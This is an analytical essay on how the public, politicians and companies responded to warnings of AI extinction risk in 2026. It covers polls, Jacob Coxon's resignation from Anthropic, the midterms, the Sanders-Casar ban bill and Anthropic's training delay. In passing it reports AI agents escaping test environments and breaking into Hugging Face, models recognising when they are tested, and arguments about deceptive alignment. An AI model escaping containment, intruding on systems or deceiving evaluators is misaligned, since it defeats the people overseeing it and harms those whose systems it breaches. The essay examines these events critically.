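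The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that don't relate to their own lives, but they didn't test these explanations. The method only compares messages, so one that comes last could still persuade many people who hear it alone. It also relies on people's guesses about what would move them, and nobody signed anything. Three of the four authors worked for organisations that plan or run campaigns and might have welcomed a clear answer about what to say. Even so, the result agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take present harms more seriously.

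If that is right, advocates will reach fewer people by talking about extinction, which is what most of them are worried about, than by talking about jobs and children. But somebody who joins a campaign because of chatbots' effects on teenagers may want rules about that and have little interest in a treaty on superintelligence.

None of these experiments included a follow-up weeks later to see whether people still held their new opinions. The Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but didn't check whether its own did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment on a different subject, in which researchers tried to change people's minds about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. A single open conversation with a chatbot, inside a survey, moved opinions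 by about half a point on a five-point scale. The effect was about a tenth as large in another group, who used an assistant that slipped in arguments over eight weeks. Open and hidden persuasion differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't measure how quickly opinions fade. But surveys that ask for an opinion straight after an argument may greatly overstate the effect the same argument would have in ordinary life.

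## September 2026: the warning reaches the general public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who trained AI models at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because the leading AI companies were gambling with people's lives. X displayed the announcement more than 100 million times within about a day, and senators of both parties soon began discussing the danger. More eminent people had been giving much the same warning for years, so his argument alone can't explain the attention it received.

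### The summer before

In late July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own agents. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compared the disclosures to cockroaches, because seeing one suggests an infestation. In a post marking their book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that the public learned only in August how much worse the OpenAI incident had been than the company first implied.

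In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, had already asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

At the start of September OpenAI told reporters that its latest model represented artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sam Altman told officials from the Group of 20 countries that things would go very wrong with cybersecurity unless people acted quite urgently. In a blog post on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", a coordinated slowdown by the industry and government intervention. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by To Vima, reported these warnings and broke the news of Coxon's resignation.

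### Two posts on a Tuesday evening

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", the kind of machine Good had imagined in 1965. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood but believed they had to build it first because no rival would be as careful. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but not fake.

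Reports disagree about the date of Coxon's post. Fortune (2026) said Monday, which was 7 September and a public holiday, while the *Journal* and the Associated Press said Tuesday. X encodes the time of posting in each post's serial number, and the number for Coxon's post shows that it went up at 8:04 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 8 September.

About 83 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed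 Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

The technology journalist Casey Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that by Thursday Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's had 41 million. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several views, though some news reports treated such figures as numbers of people. Even so, Coxon's post clearly reached far beyond the people who usually read about AI safety.

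Politicians responded within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and left-wing senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026)).

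### What Hubinger had said in 2022

Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. Newton credits Nitasha Tiku of *The Washington Post* with pointing this out in a report on 10 September. In a 2022 talk, Hubinger guessed that when an AI "thinks it can kill us, it just murders us".

In August 2022, the LessWrong user evhub published the text of a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, on the site. He argued that training would by default produce an AI that only appeared to share its makers' goals, and that most of the existential risk from AI came from this. The idea is close to what Bostrom had called the treacherous turn. The post got 105 points and 28 comments.

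Comparing 28 comments with 41 million views exaggerates the change. The LessWrong post takes more than an hour to read and was meant for specialists, while the 2026 reply is a few sentences long and answered something already spreading quickly. The reply also included an admission about his employer. But he had been saying for four years that AI might kill everyone, so neither he nor his main claim had changed. In 2022 Anthropic had no chatbot on sale, and its models had not broken into anything. By September 2026 it was one of the most valuable companies in the world.

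### Why this resignation?

Others had left these companies with warnings before Coxon did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his reach with that of two earlier resignations. The table adds Hubinger, who stayed in his job.

| Who | When | What he wrote | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | On leaving OpenAI: safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
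| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | On leaving Anthropic: "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | On leaving Anthropic: the companies are "gambling with our lives" | 159 million in two days |
| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | While still at Anthropic: "Jacob is correct here" | 41 million in two days |

The incidents are the most obvious explanation. Sharma left the same company seven months before Coxon, with a similar message, and got less than a hundredth of the attention. Between the two departures, several companies admitted losing control of some of their agents. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, wrote that people had been warning about AI risk for years, but the public hadn't been receptive. He thought the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes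 problem had changed that.

But people had also become angrier with the industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg points out that polls on data centres went from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon resigned, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built near them, and in one poll 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resent a company over their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that it is endangering their lives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the backlash before Coxon as mostly about problems people could see, such as lost jobs and power bills. The incidents and the anger both grew between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, so comparing the two resignations can't show which mattered more.

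Neither is enough by itself. Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon and published his warning only two days earlier, when the incidents were already public and people were just as angry about data centres. His post contributed to a busy weekend of discussion among people who follow AI, but the reaction was nothing like the one to Coxon's warning. The July letter, with more than 1,100 signatures, did not get that kind of reaction either.

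One difference is that Coxon had quit his job. Pachocki was still helping to run the company he was warning about, so a sceptical reader could suspect him of advertising it. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. This sacrifice makes him more believable, but it can't explain why his post spread, because he only disclosed it in an interview on Wednesday, when the post already had over 100 million views.

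The post had mentioned the resignation from the beginning, but Leike and Sharma had resigned too. Hubinger had given up nothing, but his reply may have been persuasive because he was admitting something awkward about his current employer, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Others suspected a campaign. Coxon had arranged the *Journal* story before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups in advance to spread the word. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination", considers it normal practice, and thinks nobody involved expected such a response. Press work probably helped, but it doesn't distinguish this warning from earlier ones. Hinton arranged for *The New York Times* to report his departure from Google in 2023, and the people behind the pause letter and the one-sentence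 statement had certainly planned them.

Lambert's other explanation is that "fear sells". But fear sold just as well in 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that everyone on Earth would die, so it can't explain why only one warning spread this far. Perhaps fear spreads a warning only when the source is believable, in which case this explanation depends on the others.

Some of it may have been luck. Lichtenberg describes what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. A related idea, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose, with invented figures, that people start with no idea whether a danger is real, that each forms a private impression that is right two times out of three, and that they announce their views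 one at a time. If the first two say the danger is real, the third should agree even if his own impression is that it isn't, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after him should do the same. If the danger is not real, the chance that the first two are both wrong is

⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9,

and then a million people may agree on the strength of two mistakes. A cascade can start just as easily from a correct warning, so 159 million views are no evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

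Hubinger had held his view for years, so he clearly wasn't copying anyone. The same is true of many of the researchers who supported Coxon that week, but probably of fewer of the politicians. Most likely, the incidents and the anger with the industry had made a large reaction possible, and a plain statement from somebody who had just quit was well suited to set it off. Nobody can tell from a single event how much of the rest was chance.

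### Was this the fire alarm?

Yudkowsky had predicted in 2017 that no event before AGI arrived would work like a fire alarm and let everyone react without embarrassment.

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard "the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). This is roughly what pluralistic ignorance would look like to an insider. After Hubinger and his colleagues spoke in front of tens of millions of people, a senator or a newspaper editor could raise the subject with much less risk of looking foolish.

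A fire alarm should also get people to agree that it is time to leave, and the warning did not produce that agreement. Lambert, who knows the technology well and wants people to take AI disasters seriously, considers complete extinction so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing". President Trump dismissed the warnings. Many of those who were alarmed feared different things, from cyber attacks to human extinction. Grace's account, in which each person who speaks up makes it a little easier for the next, fits better than the fire alarm does. Leike, Sharma and the July signatories had each spoken up earlier, which made Coxon's announcement less strange.

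Yudkowsky might also object to the timing. The week before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model was AGI. If the company was right, even a perfect alarm on 8 September would have come too late to contradict him. Lambert thinks the term is too vague to settle such questions, and the fact that the resignation drew more attention than OpenAI's announcement supports that view.

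### "Receipts, proof, timelines"

Critics said the post gave too little evidence. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a danger, named nobody who should step down and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", which means writing something alarming but leaving out the details.

The complaint is partly fair. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was afraid that it would, because companies in a race have to cut corners. He was predicting this from the incentives he had observed, not exposing misconduct. He did offer one observation from his work, that models often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to trust. The companies had already published much of the rest. Their own reports described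 agents escaping from tests, though this is evidence of poor control and not of a coming extinction.

Lambert also thinks people at the companies overestimate how quickly AI systems can improve themselves, and Coxon's fear depends on this happening very quickly. AI is already better than people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but Lambert expects it to remain weak at intuition and creativity for some time. He also expects human decisions about money and computers to slow its self-improvement. In his view, employees of OpenAI, and especially of Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He admits that they have repeatedly been right about AI's progress, but he doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next.

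Other critics repeated the charge of distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich. Hoes and Gilardi had found little sign of such distraction in their experiments, but their participants had not lived through a week in which one subject displaced most others.

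The suspicion that the warnings were advertising had weakened, although an executive can still benefit from a fear he sincerely holds. Coxon accused the companies instead of praising them. Wright (2026) recalled in *The Doomsday Warnings AI CEOs Gave When They First Founded Their Companies* that Altman had said AI could "lead to the end of the world" shortly before he co-founded OpenAI.

### What the polls recorded

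Soon afterwards, several pollsters asked about the danger. In a poll by *Politico* and the research firm Public First, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reported the poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The headline overstates the result, because a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified.

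At the end of the month the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. That wording is much easier to agree with than YouGov's in June 2025, when 43% said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so the difference between the two polls does not show that belief rose by 30 points.

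Two other answers in the Quinnipiac poll suggest that less had changed. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before the incidents and the resignation. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were mainly worried about AI acting by itself.

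The poll also shows that people can accept a warning without trusting the people who give it. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. At least

73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

must therefore have been worried about human survival and distrusted the executives, many of whom had been warning them about it. Distrust may even have added to the worry, since people have more reason to fear a dangerous machine if they don't trust its makers. This is a problem for the idea that a warning mainly needs respected messengers. It might explain why an employee who walked out did better than a chief scientist who stayed.

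### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov's comparison of 2023 and 2026 is the best measure of change because it tracks the same worry in both years. Concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. Liberals are roughly a quarter of American adults, so their increase would add only about five points to the national figure if nobody else changed. Because YouGov compared only two dates, the rise could have come before September.

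A second YouGov poll, taken on 18–21 September, found a similar divide between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The question covered every kind of risk, including those to jobs and privacy.

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals, so it is unlikely that they are simply less inclined to fear intelligent machines or find the idea more absurd. Both groups saw the same chatbots improve and could read about the same incidents, yet only liberals became more worried. A plausible reason is that people listen to politicians they already trust. Sanders was the best-known politician calling for a halt, while Trump dismissed the warning and his administration had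 promoted rapid AI development as a race with China.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Cruz and other prominent Republicans were worried too. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Liberals may also have become more hostile to large technology companies for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Pollsters didn't ask whose opinion people had relied on. Still, 44% of conservatives were worried about the end of humanity, so the concern is common among them too, though less so than among liberals.

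There is less evidence about whether the alarm lasted. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center report published on 9 December, found that Americans had become more worried that AI was moving too fast. Concern about the environment and education also rose, and young adults accounted for much of that rise. So people had not relaxed about AI, but some of them may have been thinking more about the environment and education than about Coxon's warning.

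## What belief has and has not changed: protest, votes and law

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans said they were worried about AI, and most also wanted something done about it. In late September the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do: 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Other pollsters got similar answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

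These figures show that few people were happy with the pace of AI development, but not that the public supports any particular plan, because "slow down" can mean a few extra weeks of testing or a worldwide treaty. Most people also distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so they probably didn't want to leave the matter to those leaders.

### Near the bottom of the list

People can want something done about AI without ranking it as urgent. In Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem, the category closest to AI got 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Gallup began that poll on 1 September, so some people answered before Coxon resigned, but the break-ins by AI agents had been in the news since July. People could name more than one problem, so they could mention AI without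 leaving out inflation.

Answers to the question can change quickly when a new danger appears. Gallup (2026) shows that less than 0.5% of people named war in the Middle East in February. The war with Iran began at the end of that month, and the figure rose to 5% in March and 8% in April. The share naming AI did not rise like that over the summer.

Many more people call AI an important issue when pollsters put it on a list. In a survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% called it one of the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But 85% said the same of the economy, 84% of the cost of living, 69% of health care and 64% of the Iran war. The five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent called more than three of the five issues "most important". People who choose that many issues may include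 some that don't matter very much to them.

In a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that concern about inflation was growing too. Inflation had been the top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in early October, a few weeks after Coxon's announcement.

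A politician can gain votes by opposing a policy that most voters want if few of them would change their vote over it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 770 of 1,000 voters want AI slowed down, but only 1% of those would change their vote over it. A candidate who agrees with them gains about 8 votes. If opposing them brings in enough campaign money to win 15 votes with advertisements about inflation, the candidate does better by opposing them. If 5% of the 770 would change their vote, agreeing with them gains about 38 votes, and the candidate does better by supporting a slowdown.

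### Few people marched

Protests about AI safety have been small. A march in London in February 2026 drew a few hundred people, while about a million gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. The London march took place long before Coxon's warning, so it can't show what the warning changed, but it does show how few people had acted on their general worry by marching. Quinnipiac's polling suggests that so many Americans are concerned that if one in every 10,000 of them marched, there would be nearly 20,000 marchers.

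A few people have done more than march. Members of the group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters when they moved to California to campaign. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thought nobody could accuse them of insincerity. He found most safety researchers much less convincing, because they discuss the end of humanity in the tone of a technical report. In November, the researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in a long and carefully qualified post that there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year problems with AI would leave readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg wrote that if he believed such a thing he would be out of his mind.

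He may be right about how this looks to outsiders, but calm is weak evidence of insincerity. Surgeons discuss fatal illnesses calmly, and a researcher who panicked in public would give people a different reason not to listen. Wennerberg also described a talk by Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry, where he asked why the people who fear extinction and the people who oppose data centres seemed so disconnected. The audience laughed, so even people who disliked AI companies could still find the subject funny that autumn.

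### Forty out of forty-one

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November, but AI had little to do with the result. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

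Many voters did act when they could vote on data centres directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review such projects. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes, whereas liberals and conservatives had come to disagree more about whether AI might end humanity.

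People objected to electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment, so these shouldn't be counted as votes about extinction. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI did. Persily also thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Still, the results show that people who would never name AI as their main concern will vote against part of the industry when companies try to build near their homes.

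The election may matter more for its effect on Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety rules had done well, and it thought strong legislation had become much more likely. One of the industry's networks, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It supported candidates from both parties.

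In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Law firms have some interest in warning companies about investigations, though Transformer drew a similar conclusion about legislation. Mamo pointed out that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Texas's governor lost and Pennsylvania's won, so it isn't clear from the results whether the change helped them.

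### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that was close to what the advocates wanted. They called for it on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted about his resignation. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, report that a series of AI-powered cyberattacks had prompted the call. Coxon may have helped them get attention when they published the bill on 23 September.

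Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before putting such systems into use. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several people working at AI companies supported the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that he was not speaking for his employer and that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

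The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts of the definition would be hard to apply. AI already beats nearly everyone at some mental tasks and does badly at others, so officials would have to decide when it had exceeded people overall. Nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a system could destroy humanity, so a regulator would have to rely on warning signs and choose in advance which ones count.

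Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, even from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The Democrats take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto needs two-thirds of both houses. Some Democrats would probably oppose a ban on superintelligence as well.

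States have gone further than Congress. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is much less demanding than the Sanders-Casar bill, and it became law a year before Coxon's warning, when the danger was getting far less attention.

### Six weeks, or about two days

AI companies can act without waiting for Congress. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its work on alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

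The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much difference the training delay would make. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), it found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is between

2/42 ≈ 5% and 3/42 ≈ 7%

of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible, since smaller experiments continued at Anthropic and other companies kept training. The estimate also depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. And it measures only delay, so if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or better at following their makers' intentions, that benefit wouldn't show up in the two or three days.

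Anthropic's delay is real action, and the company probably lost something by it. But the delay is hard to attribute to a change in public belief, because Amodei was already discussing the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky in 2013.

### Reasons that have little to do with belief

If Amodei and his competitors have worried about the danger for years, something other than disbelief must be keeping them from slowing down much, and the obvious candidate is rivalry. In an invented example, two companies agree that the chance of a disaster is 10% if both race, 8% if only one slows down, and 2% if both do. A company that slows down alone removes only a fifth of the danger and gives up its lead. If it also thinks its competitor is more careless, it may conclude that slowing down alone would make things worse, which is how Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic. Both companies would be safer if a government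 made them slow down together.

The same problem exists between countries. An American official may fully believe the warning and still oppose a pause because he expects China to carry on. Persuading him that AI is dangerous won't help unless he also thinks an agreement is possible and that inspectors could tell if China broke it. Rivalry with China is a weaker excuse for rejecting rules that would barely slow anyone down, such as requirements to report incidents.

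The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offered a broader theory in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the tragedy of the commons, many people overuse something they share, such as a fishing ground, and can learn from the damage. By contrast, Wiener argued, societies neglect very rare catastrophes because people can't recall anything similar, very large numbers of deaths leave them numb, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter those who create the risk.

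The last reason would apply even if everyone believed the warning. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The average loss to the world is

0.01 × $50 trillion = $500 billion.

But the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own average loss is at most $10 billion. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $20 billion, the company would save money by skipping it. In an extinction there would be no courts and nobody to sue. After the election, Persily similarly said that existing liability law could deal with some harms from AI but not with the existential risk.

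Wiener's two psychological reasons fit AI less well. He expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. But by September 2026 most Americans said they were concerned about human survival, while the typical AI researcher in earlier surveys had thought human extinction unlikely. The public does seem concerned, although the questions are too different for a proper comparison. His theory fits better if it is about what people rank as urgent.

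Another possibility is that companies deliberately spread doubt. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed how a small group of well-connected scientists helped to delay action on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. The scientists could do this without winning the scientific argument, because waiting seemed reasonable if the public and politicians thought that experts still disagreed.

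Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, applied this history to AI in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought most doubt about superintelligence was honest at the time, but warned that large companies might gain a strong financial motive to encourage it. He thought they would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and there were already many sincere sceptics to quote.

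Eight years later the industry has mostly taken a different approach. The heads of several leading companies say openly that their technology is dangerous and ask for government oversight, while investors and executives fund election campaigns. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, summed up the message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really". His summary may be unfair to some of the companies, but those that want to avoid strict rules can sensibly agree that AI is dangerous and object to each particular bill. Far more people believed the warning by 2026 than one would expect if organised doubt had been the main obstacle. Organised doubt could still become important if a strict bill comes close to passing and companies want to persuade wavering senators that the danger is exaggerated.

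### Is three months long enough?

It may be too early to judge. Laws usually follow public opinion by years. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and cigarette advertisements stayed on television until 1971. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. By early December 2026, only three months had passed since Coxon's resignation, and the Congress elected in that time hadn't met yet.

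This is a good reason not to conclude that the September warning failed, but it is less convincing for the earlier warnings. In April 2023, 46% of Americans already told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and three and a half years later Congress had still done little. Rowland and Molina's warning led to a national ban on most CFC sprays in less than four years, even though the public was much less concerned about extinction.

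A normal delay could also be too long. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that an AI able to replace researchers at the leading companies would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, a law that took as long as the warnings on cigarette packets would arrive about 15 years late. People who expect slower progress can be more patient, but they should say what they expect to happen and by when. For example, they might expect the new Congress to pass at least a law requiring independent safety tests before the end of 2028. If it doesn't, and most Americans still want such tests, it will be much harder to explain the lack of a law as a normal delay.

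### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

Many people who say that AI could wipe out humanity may not believe it firmly enough to act. In YouGov's October 2025 poll, some people called two nearly opposite predictions about AI likely. If people hold their beliefs this loosely, weak belief may be the problem, even though the percentages who say they believe are high.

The political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960 when asked whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Their answers changed so much that he concluded that a minority had real opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random. Later researchers attributed part of the change to vague questions, and questions about the end of humanity can be vague too.

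Pollsters could use the same method for AI by asking the same people several times over a year. If 53% say each time that AI is likely to destroy humanity, but a third of them are different people each time, many of them have no settled opinion. The national figure would not show this because the changes cancel out. If the same people gave the same answer each time, that would be better evidence of belief, though some may be repeating an answer they remember.

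A second test would be to compare the savings of worried and unworried people of the same age and income. Someone who is sure that humanity has only 15 years left has less reason to save for a pension or take out a 30-year loan. A small difference wouldn't prove that the worried people were insincere, since someone who puts the danger at 10% should still save for the 90% chance that it doesn't happen. But if people who say extinction is nearly certain within 20 years save as much as everyone else, their answers probably don't mean what they appear to.

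Surveys could also mention a cost, which Quinnipiac's question about safety standards didn't. Researchers could ask people to choose between pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes and petrol prices, then work out how much more tax or how high a petrol price people would accept to get the AI policy they prefer. This would show whether the 77% who want AI stopped or slowed would pay anything to make that happen.

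None of these tests would show whether people hold back because they see nothing useful to do. Researchers could test that by taking people who have given the same worried answer several times and offering a random half of them a specific, easy task, such as calling their senator before a vote on a safety bill, with the number and the date supplied. If many of that half call and hardly anyone in the other half does, people had been held back by the lack of an easy way to act. If few people offered the task call, it would seem that they either don't believe the warning very firmly or don't think it important enough for a five-minute call. The votes on data centres suggest that opportunity matters, but those voters were already at the polls, and many had their own electricity bills in mind.
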